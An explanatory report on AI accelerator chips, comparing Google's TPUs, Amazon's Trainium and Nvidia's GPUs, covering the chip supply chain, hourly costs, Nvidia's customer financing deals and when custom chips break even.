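# Custom AI chips, merchant GPUs and the concentration of computing power

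## How AI accelerators are designed, made and sold

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the large matrix calculations used in AI much faster than a general-purpose processor can. AI companies train and run their models on hundreds of thousands of these chips. Nvidia, an American company that began with graphics chips for video games, dominates the market. Its biggest customers include the large cloud companies, which are designing their own chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia (Goldman, 2025, *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet*).

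A merchant chip is one that its designer sells to any buyer, as Nvidia does with its graphics processing units (GPUs). A custom chip is one that a company designs, or has a partner help design, for its own data centres. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium both began as custom chips, but a company may later sell such chips to others. Google has started to sell complete TPU systems to outside firms, according to *TPUv7*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025).

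The largest owners of data centres, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. The heaviest users are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What the chips compute

A neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, or weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) gives the example of three inputs and two neurons, which require six multiplications. A programmer can write these as one multiplication of a list of inputs by a grid of weights, or matrix. The networks that Google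 ran in 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights, and Nvidia now builds systems for models with a trillion weights.

Training sets the weights. The developer repeatedly feeds examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. A run can occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must exchange results constantly, so the links between them matter nearly as much as their own speed. Inference is using the finished model to answer a request. It happens each time a user asks a question, has to be quick, and can often use less precise numbers. When a language model writes text, how fast the chip reads weights from memory can matter more than how fast it does arithmetic.

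GPUs and TPUs do this arithmetic differently. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work at once, but each must fetch its numbers from storage on the chip and put the result back, according to Google Cloud's technical guide *TPU architecture*. These transfers take time and energy, but the design lets programmers use the same chip for graphics, climate models or molecular simulation.

A TPU avoids most memory traffic with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. For example, suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and there are two neurons, one with weights 2, 1 and 4 and the other with weights 3, 1 and 2. The grid has three rows and two columns, and the chip first loads one neuron's weights into each column. Each input enters its own row from the left, one step later than the input above it, while running totals move down the columns. In step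 one, the top-left cell computes 1 × 2 = 2. In step two, this total moves down and the cell below adds 2 × 1 to make 4, while the first input moves right and starts the second column with 1 × 3 = 3. In step three, the left column finishes at 4 + 3 × 4 = 16, and the right column reaches 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. In step four, the right column finishes at 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. The array does six multiplications but reads each input only once and never sends a partial total to memory. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells and ran at 700 million steps a second, for a peak of 92 trillion operations a second.

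A systolic array is poor at almost everything except multiplying matrices, but GPUs and the chips built around these arrays have become more alike. Nvidia has put dedicated matrix units, called Tensor Cores, in its GPUs since 2017. TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 have units for other arithmetic besides their arrays. *NeuronCore-v3 Architecture*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, lists a systolic array and three more flexible engines in Trainium2.

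Custom chips and Nvidia's GPUs also differ in their software. CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2006, is a set of programming tools and ready-made code that lets programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Few AI researchers write CUDA code themselves. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each calculation to a routine that engineers have already tuned for the chip. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia counted more than 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other tools, and said that over half of its engineers work on software. TPUs and Trainium chips each need their own compiler to translate a model into instructions. Far fewer outside programmers have experience with these tools, and Patel and colleagues consider this one of the TPU's main weaknesses.

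### One chip from design to data centre

Most of the important firms in this industry are involved in producing Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU. Google's engineers start with the architecture, deciding how many systolic arrays, how much memory and which links to other chips it will have. They have to guess what models will look like when the chip arrives. A cofounder of Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, told Goldman that a new AI chip takes 18 to 36 months to deliver, and that his team therefore works closely with Anthropic.

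In the next step, physical design, engineers turn the architecture into an exact layout of transistors and wires that a factory can print. Nvidia does this work itself, while Google shares it with Broadcom, an American chip company through which it also buys the finished chips.

Neither Google nor Nvidia owns a chip factory. A foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, prints the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, which relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity in the two most relevant manufacturing generations, 5 and 3 nanometres.

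A processor die needs fast memory to be useful. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging joins the dies and stacks into one unit. In CoWoS, TSMC's main version, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with shorter, denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows.

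These shared suppliers limit how many accelerators can be made, whoever designs them, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs still depends on much the same factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates the components used in 2024 and 2025 by the four leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Memory then became the constraint, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Wafers were easier to get because the four used only about 11% of the most advanced capacity and could outbid makers of phones and PCs for more.

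Packaged chips next need an interconnect, the links and switches that let many accelerators work as one machine. Google mounts four Ironwood chips on a tray and 16 trays in a rack, then wires the rack's 64 chips as a cube, four to a side. Each chip links to six others, and chips on the cube's outer faces make some of those links through optical switches, either to the opposite face or to another rack. Up to 144 racks, or 9,216 chips, can form one network. Nvidia's counterpart, NVLink, joined 72 GPUs within a rack in the Blackwell generation. Between racks, Nvidia's customers can use its InfiniBand or Ethernet equipment, a business it expanded by buying the network company Mellanox in 2020.

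Racks go into data centres, where electricity is often scarce. Patel and colleagues judged in November 2025 that power was Google's main bottleneck. Some neoclouds have turned to cryptocurrency miners, which already had large power connections. The neocloud Fluidstack leased space from one of these miners, TeraWulf, and Google promised to cover the rent if Fluidstack could not. Without such a promise, financing is difficult because a lease typically runs for 15 years or more, while a cluster of GPUs is worth running for only four or five.

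The final customer is an AI lab. Anthropic rents some Ironwood chips by the hour from Google Cloud and buys others from Broadcom in complete racks, which Fluidstack installs. Nvidia's GPUs usually go through a server maker to a hyperscaler or neocloud, which rents them out.

### Margins, hourly costs and units of computing power

Gross margin is the share of a product's price that remains after the direct cost of making it. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, so on average its prices were close to four times its direct costs. Gross margin leaves out research, salaries and other overheads, but at Nvidia these are small relative to sales: operating expenses were $9.2 billion in a quarter with $115.8 billion of revenue. A lab that rents TPUs from Google pays both Google's margin and the margin Broadcom charged Google for the chips.

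Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the full cost of running an accelerator, including purchase, power, housing and networking. Analysts usually give it per hour. An Nvidia GPU could cost up to $40,000 in 2025. At that price, the purchase alone costs $1.14 an hour over four years (35,040 hours), or 91 cents an hour over five, so the assumed lifetime changes TCO considerably. TCO also depends on whose cost is being measured. Patel and his co-authors estimated that an Ironwood chip costs Anthropic $1.60 an hour, which includes Google's profit.

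A useful comparison of AI chips divides each chip's hourly cost by the work it actually completes in an hour. A chip with a low hourly cost can still be expensive to use if it completes little work. Engineers measure this work, and the size of training runs, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Real programs reach only part of a chip's advertised speed; Patel and colleagues give 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's GPUs.

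Researchers add up the computing power of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia GPU that went on sale in 2022. A chip with twice the H100's computing power counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out differences in memory, software and the links between chips, so two fleets with equal totals may not be equally good for a given job. Owning capacity is also different from using it, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts the two separately.

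### How Google, Amazon and Nvidia got here

Google's engineers discussed special chips for its data centres as early as 2006 but saw no need for them, because the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare processors at almost no cost. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) attributes the change of mind to a 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition by neural network would require Google to double its data centres. Google set out to make a chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and its engineers designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months.

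Google's first TPU went into service in 2015 and did only inference; Google bought GPUs for training. This made the chip simpler to design because inference could use 8-bit whole numbers. Multiplying these can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. Google's early uses of the TPU included search ranking, Google Translate and AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go.

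Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six applications that represented 95% of Google's inference work. On average it ran about 15 to 30 times faster than an Nvidia K80 GPU or an Intel processor of the same period, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The comparison favoured Google, because its own staff ran its own programs under strict response-time limits that left the GPU partly idle, and the K80 predated Nvidia's matrix units. The results explain why Google continued with the TPU, but they have little bearing on chips sold today. A more lasting finding was that four of the six applications had to wait for data from memory. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the GPU's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's achieved speed.

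By 2018 Google had a TPU that could train models as well as run them, and in February of that year it began renting the chip to cloud customers, who could not buy it. Each board carried four chips and 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud TPU Machine Learning Accelerators Now Beta* (2018). TOP500's *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud* gave the price as $6.50 per board per hour.

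Amazon made chips for its general cloud business before it made AI chips. In 2015 it paid $350 million for Annapurna Labs, a start-up that three veterans of Intel and Broadcom had founded four years earlier. Annapurna first made chips that handled storage and network traffic in Amazon's data centres, and later a general-purpose processor, Graviton. Its first AI chip, Inferentia, came out in 2019 and was designed for inference. In December 2020 Amazon announced Trainium, a training chip due out the next year. Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services, said that to keep improving what customers got for their money in training, "we're going to have to invest in our own chips", as Waters (2020) reported in *With Trainium Chip, AWS Lowers Cost Barrier to Machine Learning Training*.

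Anthropic asked to try Amazon's Trainium chips in 2022, and its cofounder Tom Brown told Goldman that some basic functions failed when he ran small networks on them over a weekend. Amazon fixed the faults as Anthropic reported them. Anthropic now runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to Schultz's article on Amazon's own site, *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*.

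Nvidia already held the dominant position that both companies were trying to escape. Researchers had used its GPUs to train AlexNet, the network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012, and many later researchers learned the field using CUDA. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies rushed to buy accelerators. Nvidia's annual revenue rose from about $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $215.9 billion three years later. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the autumn 2026 quarter, the first it reported after its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive. Data centres supplied about 93% of that quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

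### Two disputes

Sums this large have led to a dispute over who will keep the profit. Nvidia may keep it if its software, networks and pace of new designs remain hard to match. Cloud companies may take a large share, since they avoid paying Nvidia's margin whenever a custom chip does the work of a GPU. Or the profit may go to Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers, whose sales depend less on which designer wins.

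A separate dispute concerns power over AI. Only a few firms can assemble enough accelerators to train the largest models, and even fewer make the most important parts. Critics fear that these companies can decide who gets to build advanced AI and on what terms. Others think this concentration makes oversight more practical, because a government can track a few suppliers and very large data centres far more easily than thousands of small ones. Custom chips complicate both positions because they add chip designers and sellers but still rely on largely the same factories.

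## The case that Nvidia will keep most of the profit

People who expect Nvidia to keep most of the profit usually grant that other companies can design good chips. They argue that buyers also pay for software that works, systems that arrive on time and hardware they can later rent out, and that Nvidia is well ahead on these. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, made a large part of this argument in Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an August 2026 essay on why the company was guaranteeing part of the cost of a data centre for OpenAI.

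### Software written for CUDA

A lab that moves away from Nvidia can keep much of its model code, since PyTorch works on several kinds of chip, but it needs new versions of the tuned low-level routines that the code relies on. Its engineers must adapt each routine to the new chip's memory and network, check that it gives the same answers as the old one, and repeat the work when the model's design changes. Until they finish, the new chip runs below its potential speed. Patel and colleagues attribute a large share of the gap between advertised and achieved speed to software, and they count the many free libraries for CUDA as an advantage for Nvidia. In late 2025 Google had excellent internal tools for the TPU but did not offer them to outside customers.

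Switching from Nvidia to another chip costs about the same whether a company uses a thousand chips or a million, so the cost deters small buyers far more than large ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that switching takes $50 million of engineers' time and the new chip is 20% cheaper to run. A company that spends $50 million a year on computing would save $10 million a year and need five years to recover the cost, by which time its chips would be due for replacement. A lab that spends $5 billion a year would save $1 billion a year and recover the cost in under three weeks.

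CUDA therefore does the least to keep frontier labs buying from Nvidia, and those labs place some of the largest orders. Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts and can write its own routines for the TPU, and Google trained its Gemini 3 model entirely on TPUs. Nvidia's best answer is in Huang's essay, which describes CUDA as a common platform on which Nvidia's engineers and outside developers keep improving systems that customers have already installed, so a GPU may do more work in its third year than in its first.

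### Data centres sold as one system

Nvidia used to sell mainly chips and boards, but now sells whole racks. Its newest, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, switches and cables. Engineers can make the rack work more like a single large chip by designing these parts together. Selling the rack also lets Nvidia earn a margin on more of the customer's bill. According to Patel and colleagues, the parts on which it earns a margin include processors, switches, network cards, system memory, cabling and connectors.

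Huang expects each generation of equipment at the Ohio data centre to include about 1.5 million GPUs and to bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU. The top price for a single GPU in 2025 was about $40,000. Future GPUs will cost more, but the difference also reflects everything else that Nvidia sells with them. In *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* (2026), Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, calculates from Huang's figures that Nvidia would receive $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt of capacity. He compares this with the $50 billion to $60 billion that Huang has given as the full cost of a gigawatt, including buildings and power. These are a seller's projections, but if they are roughly right, Nvidia would collect well over half of what such a site costs.

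Nvidia's networking advantage is smaller against Google than against a newcomer. Google has linked TPUs within and across racks since 2017, and Patel and colleagues call its network the only real rival to NVLink.

### A new generation every year

Nvidia now releases a new generation of accelerators about once a year, and its customers move to each one quickly. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, about 17% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Sales of older chips fall just as fast. By autumn 2025, Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, was bringing in only about $2 billion a quarter.

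This pace is hard on a company that needs 18 to 36 months to deliver a chip. Its engineers must design for competition with the Nvidia product they expect in two or three years, and if they are six months late, they may have to compete with the one after that. Google's record suggests that a determined rival can narrow the gap. Patel and colleagues report that the sixth TPU generation nearly matched the H100's peak speed, but two years later. The next TPU, Ironwood, came close to Nvidia's Blackwell generation about a year after Blackwell's release. Nvidia was still first both times, and a year's lead is valuable when labs are competing to train the next model, but it protects Nvidia much less than the lead it had in 2022.

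### Supply reserved years ahead

Memory makers and packaging firms hesitate to build new factories without guaranteed orders. Nvidia promises to buy their parts and production capacity long before its own customers have paid. In the autumn 2025 quarter, it increased its supply commitments by 63%. Shilov reports that a year later these commitments had reached $390 billion, and that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion.

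Nvidia's direct costs were about $29 billion in the latest quarter. If the $390 billion is nearly all for parts and production, it would cover more than three years of output at the current rate, so Nvidia either has bought very far ahead or expects to sell much more than it does now. The purchases extend even to substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit. Nvidia announced agreements for them with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners*.

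A rival with a better chip gains little from it if Nvidia has already reserved the memory the chip needs. These reservations may be Nvidia's strongest protection while the memory shortage lasts, but they could become a burden once it ends. If demand falls, Nvidia will still have to pay for parts it cannot use, while a company that ordered less can buy at lower prices. Rivals with enough cash can also commit to buying supply in advance.

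### Chips that many clouds can rent out

Huang argues in his essay that Nvidia's software raises the value of a used chip. He says that because so many developers write for CUDA, a GPU can do many kinds of work, and an owner who loses one customer can rent it to another. That makes the GPU "rentable and financeable": a lender who has to seize it can expect to find a buyer.

Resale value can matter as much as the purchase price. The purchase cost of $1.14 an hour for a $40,000 GPU assumes the GPU is worthless after four years. If the owner can then sell it for $10,000, the cost falls to 86 cents an hour. A rival chip with no resale market would have to sell for $30,000 to match that, even if it did the same work. Lenders also charge less, or lend more, when they trust the collateral.

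Some evidence suggests that old GPUs keep their value. On Nvidia's earnings call in November 2025, managers said cloud providers were sold out and customers were fully using even the Ampere generation from 2020, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift. But customers will use almost any accelerator during a shortage. Owners will learn what a five-year-old GPU is worth once new ones are easy to get, and Nvidia's yearly releases may then push the price down. Burke similarly says that lenders find GPUs awkward as collateral because the chips depreciate on a product schedule that only Nvidia controls.

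TPUs are also becoming easier to rent out. Oracle plans to offer Google's eighth-generation TPUs from 2027, which would make it the first major cloud provider besides Google to do so (Parekh 2026, *AI: Google's TPU Moment*).

### How Nvidia finances its customers

Nvidia earns far more cash than it needs to run its business, and has used some of it to help customers buy its products. It buys shares in these customers, insures their lenders and guarantees their leases.

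OpenAI is the most prominent example of a customer in which Nvidia has invested. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages as the systems were deployed, according to the announcement, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *OpenAI and NVIDIA Announce Strategic Partnership to Deploy 10 Gigawatts*. The letter of intent did not bind either side, and in early 2026 the plan became a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic and in neoclouds including CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and Nscale. According to VectorShift, Huang said that the investments widen the reach of CUDA and that he expected extraordinary returns from once-in-a-generation companies.

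In August 2026 Nvidia announced financing arrangements worth $500 billion with six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. The firms can finance computing equipment, with the equipment as collateral. According to Burke, Nvidia offered to insure them against a fall in the equipment's value, up to 25% of the collateral. The investors carry most of the risk, but Nvidia, which knows the most about future GPUs, has agreed to share it.

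A week later, Nvidia (2026) announced the Ohio guarantee. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own a campus in Pike County with 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, all of it using Nvidia's systems. OpenAI will rent the campus for 20 years. Nvidia said it would provide credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the other 3.75, and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The credit support covers land, power and buildings, but not the GPUs.

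The press release gave no amount for the guarantee, but news reports that day put it at up to $105 billion, and Nvidia's quarterly filing for the period to July 26, 2026 confirms the figure. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* describes the $105 billion as a ceiling on Nvidia's total liability under several related guarantees, which cover the data centre, its power supply and transmission lines. Nvidia had considered a much larger commitment in July, when *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described a possible $250 billion guarantee plus $350 billion in financing for chips.

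Nvidia would owe money only if something went wrong, and only for part of the loss. According to The State of AI, a commentary site, Nvidia would pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever the owner could recover from a new tenant or a sale. If the minimum were $60 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $45 billion, for example, Nvidia would pay $15 billion. The guarantee takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030, as buildings open, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

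The most widely repeated number, OpenAI's $600 billion of spending on Nvidia equipment through 2030, is also the least firm. Parekh writes that OpenAI had committed to spending it, but Huang calls it an "opportunity". He bases it on about 12 gigawatts of "existing and planned commitments", which could grow to about 16 if Nvidia extends its support in Ohio. The $600 billion is therefore a forecast by the seller, and it depends partly on plans that OpenAI can still change and on an option that Nvidia has not yet used.

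### The charge of circular financing

Critics call these deals circular. Nvidia gives a lab money or credit, the lab uses it to obtain more Nvidia systems, and Nvidia reports higher sales. Those sales raise its share price, which allows it to finance the next customer. Such sales are poor evidence of what buyers would pay with their own money. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) connected the Ohio guarantee with fears of artificial demand for chips. *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (Axios, 2026) raised the possibility of a bubble that endangers the wider financial system.

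Nvidia rejects the charge. "No. OpenAI will pay the lease," Huang writes in his essay, comparing the guarantee to reserving memory or packaging in advance. OpenAI is therefore supposed to pay with money from its own business, but Huang suggests elsewhere in the essay that it could not have leased the site without help. He writes that frontier labs may have strong demand and fast-growing revenue but still lack the credit record to finance such buildings on their own. So Nvidia's credit does create some sales that would otherwise have come later or gone to someone else.

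Whether those sales are artificial depends on how much OpenAI's own customers pay it. A bank that lends to a growing manufacturer also creates orders for machines, and the lending is sound if the manufacturer sells enough goods to repay the loan. If OpenAI's customers pay enough to cover 20 years of rent, the Ohio campus will look like an ordinary investment that Nvidia helped to start early. Otherwise, Nvidia will have given back part of the profit it booked on the equipment.

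The amounts so far are too small to explain most of Nvidia's sales. Its $30 billion stake in OpenAI equals about 14% of its $212 billion revenue in the latest two quarters. Huang says most of its business will continue to come from cloud companies and other large firms that finance themselves. The guarantees are a greater worry because they would fall due at a bad time. The State of AI points out that Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent, when other labs might also be unable to take over a site of this size. Huang's argument that any of Nvidia's customers could use the building is weakest in that case. Nvidia could afford to lose the $105 billion, which is about four months of operating profit at the latest rate, but a slump that made OpenAI insolvent would also reduce Nvidia's sales and leave it with parts it had promised to buy.

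Patel and colleagues think the charge of circularity is misplaced. They argue that Nvidia buys shares in the labs to avoid cutting its prices, because a price cut would lower its gross margin and alarm investors, while an investment would not. In November 2025, they estimated that the threat of switching to TPUs had saved OpenAI about 30% on its whole fleet of Nvidia GPUs before it had installed any TPUs. They made this estimate before the planned $100 billion investment shrank to $30 billion, so the saving is probably smaller now.

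Such a discount may not show up in Nvidia's reported gross margin. Suppose a lab buys systems for $100 that cost Nvidia $25 to make, so Nvidia reports a margin of 75%. Nvidia also pays the lab $30 for new shares. If the shares are worth $30, Nvidia has made a fair trade and its true margin is still 75%. If they turn out to be worthless, the lab has in effect paid $70, and Nvidia's true margin is $45 out of $70, or 64%, although it still reports 75%. Measuring how much profit Nvidia keeps therefore also requires tracking the value of its investments and any payments on its guarantees.

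Other chip companies offer similar help. Google has invested in Anthropic and promised to cover Fluidstack's rent, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of its shares as part of a 6-gigawatt order. Burke, whose firm does business with many technology companies, including some he writes about, still regards credit as a new advantage for Nvidia. He argues that AMD has no comparable arrangement with outside lenders and that Broadcom leaves its customers to finance their own buildings, so a lab short of credit may choose Nvidia even when another chip would be cheaper to run.

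### Neoclouds and rival chips

Nvidia's investments may also keep competitors out of data centres. Patel and colleagues name seven neoclouds with Nvidia as an investor: CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Together, Lambda, Firmus and Nscale. They write that these companies have a strong incentive to avoid competing equipment, and describe TPUs, AMD's GPUs and even Arista's network switches as "off limits". This is partly because the newest GPUs are scarce. Neoclouds need them early to survive, and Nvidia decides who gets them, so neocloud managers may prefer not to annoy a company that is both their main supplier and a shareholder.

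This argument is about incentives, and Patel and colleagues do not cite a contract that forbids rival chips. They describe how Google got around the problem by working with Fluidstack and the former cryptocurrency miners. They expected more neoclouds to have to choose between hosting TPUs and keeping their place in the queue for Rubin systems. If Nvidia's influence deters neoclouds from hosting TPUs, it probably slows the spread of TPUs and raises Google's costs, since Google has to find and support less experienced hosts.

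The Ohio agreement is different because it openly excludes other chips. Burke calls it a purchase of exclusivity, which closes the largest campus in OpenAI's plans to AMD and Broadcom. He adds that Nvidia can offer the same terms elsewhere and choose who receives them. But the restriction applies only to that site, so OpenAI can still use other chips elsewhere. In October 2026, two months after the announcement, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs. Parekh notes that OpenAI was also advertising for an engineer to adapt its leading models to TPUs.

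### What to expect if this view is right

The clearest prediction is that if Nvidia has the power its supporters describe, it will pass rising costs on to customers and keep its gross margin. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, the finance chief, acknowledged that parts were getting more expensive and said the company was working to hold its margin in the mid-seventies. It has done so, reporting 73.4% for that quarter, 75.0% for the one that ended in July 2026 and 74.8% for the next. Fiscal 2028 will be a harder test because, according to Shilov, rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that year. If the margin fell into the sixties for several quarters, that would suggest that suppliers were taking more of the profit or that customers had found good alternatives.

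Market share is harder to interpret, since Nvidia can lose share and still earn more in a fast-growing market. Its data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026, while Google was signing up outside customers for the TPU. That growth fits the view that Nvidia will keep most of the profit, but a shortage helps every seller. A better test will come when memory and packaging are plentiful and buyers can choose freely. If Nvidia's supporters are right, it will still receive most of the world's spending on accelerators then, and its older GPUs will rent for more than rival chips of similar speed and age.

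The frontier labs already look like an exception. OpenAI has agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and about 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom. If Nvidia supplies the 12 to 16 gigawatts that Huang expects, it would have 43% to 50% of the three companies' total, before counting any TPUs. Parekh links about half of Anthropic's computing commitments to Google's chips, though he includes a $114.5 billion Google Cloud contract that may cover other services. One could allow for such losses and still make a cautious case for Nvidia, based on the many buyers that cannot write their own software or want hardware they can easily resell.

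Nvidia's spending on customers is another test of its advantages. The difference between Shilov's two totals suggests that it has now committed about $150 billion to them, more than one quarter's revenue. If its advantages are as strong as its supporters believe, Nvidia should need to commit less per dollar of sales as the labs grow and establish their own credit. If the commitments grow faster than revenue, Nvidia is probably paying more to keep its customers, whatever gross margin it reports.

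## The case that cloud companies gain by designing their own chips

Nvidia's largest customers design their own chips mainly to avoid paying its margin. A cloud company can also fit its own chip to the models it already runs, and ask Nvidia for better terms on the GPUs it still buys. Larger buyers gain more in each of these ways, since designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes ten thousand or a million.

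### When a custom chip pays for itself

The cost of a custom chip still includes profits for the foundry, the memory maker and usually a design partner. Even so, Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that an Ironwood chip cost Google about 44% less to own and run than a GPU in Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 system.

The company has to weigh this saving against the development cost, F, which covers engineers' salaries, design software, test versions and the programs that make the chip usable. Let p be the price of a merchant GPU, c the cost of making one more custom chip, and r the custom chip's performance as a fraction of the GPU's. Each custom chip replaces a fraction r of a GPU, for a net saving of rp − c, so the company recovers its development cost after F/(rp − c) chips.

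Suppose, for illustration, that F is $500 million, p is $35,000, c is $15,000 and r is 0.8. Each custom chip then saves $28,000 of GPU spending and costs $15,000, for a net saving of $13,000. Dividing $500 million by $13,000 gives about 38,500 chips.

The table shows what happens as r changes. Its last column adds the costs of power, cooling, networking and space, which the simple formula leaves out. A company with slower chips needs more chips for the same work, so it pays more of these costs. The column assumes that they total $15,000 per chip over its life, whoever designed it.

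| Relative performance (r) | Net saving per chip | Chips needed to break even | Chips needed with hosting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $20,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.8 | $13,000 | 38,500 | 50,000 |
| 0.7 | $9,500 | 52,600 | 100,000 |
| 0.6 | $6,000 | 83,300 | never |
| 0.5 | $2,500 | 200,000 | never |
| 0.4 | −$1,000 | never | never |

When r falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the break-even volume rises fivefold. If r is below about 0.43 (c divided by p), each chip costs more than the GPU spending it replaces, so no volume is large enough to break even. Hosting costs raise this minimum to 0.6, though it would be lower for a custom chip that uses less power than the GPU.

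Delays matter because r compares the custom chip with whatever Nvidia is selling when the custom chip arrives. If engineers design for an r of 0.8 and Nvidia meanwhile doubles its performance at the same price, r drops to 0.4. The company has already spent the $500 million and would lose another $1,000 on every chip it made, so its best choice is to cancel. A company that expects to cancel half its designs has to recover $1 billion from each one that succeeds, which doubles the break-even volume to about 77,000.

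These volumes are small for the largest buyers. Anthropic alone has agreed to take up to a million Ironwood chips, 26 times the basic break-even volume. A company that needs 20,000 accelerators would fall short of that volume and would do better to buy or rent someone else's. Custom chips can also be much cheaper to buy than Nvidia's. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of $20,000 to $25,000 for Amazon's Trainium3 and about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200. On purchase price alone, a buyer would save money if Trainium3 did more than 38% to 47% of the GB200's work.

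### A chip fitted to known work

Google knows which models will run on a TPU because it writes most of them, whereas Nvidia has to design for thousands of customers. Until 2023, Google's main AI workload was recommendation, the ranking of search results and advertisements. Recommendation models do little arithmetic for each piece of data they read, so Google could build TPUs with far less peak speed than Nvidia's GPUs of the same years. Google also gave TPUs a separate unit, called SparseCore, to look up entries in the very large tables that these models use.

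Google also ran its chips further below their limits than Nvidia did. According to Patel and colleagues, it accepted lower peak performance to reduce failures, which cause downtime and require spares. A merchant seller would find this harder because buyers compare advertised speeds.

Google changed its TPU design when language models became its main concern. In the sixth generation, it enlarged each systolic array from 128 by 128 cells to 256 by 256. Peak speed doubled on the same manufacturing process, with a similar area of silicon and less power.

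A company that owns both the chip and the model can also adjust the model to suit the chip. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast interview, Patel argues that the largest gains come from designing the model, the low-level routines and the chip together. In one of his examples, however, the Chinese lab DeepSeek shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and TPUs run that model poorly. Labs outside Google have usually designed for GPUs, so Nvidia gets some of this benefit without owning the models.

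The main danger of designing a chip in-house is that the workload changes before the chip is ready. In 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that it takes about four years to get from the start of development to large-scale use. As a cautionary example it cited Google's TPUv4i, which was designed for inference but could not run PaLM, Google's best language model at the time.

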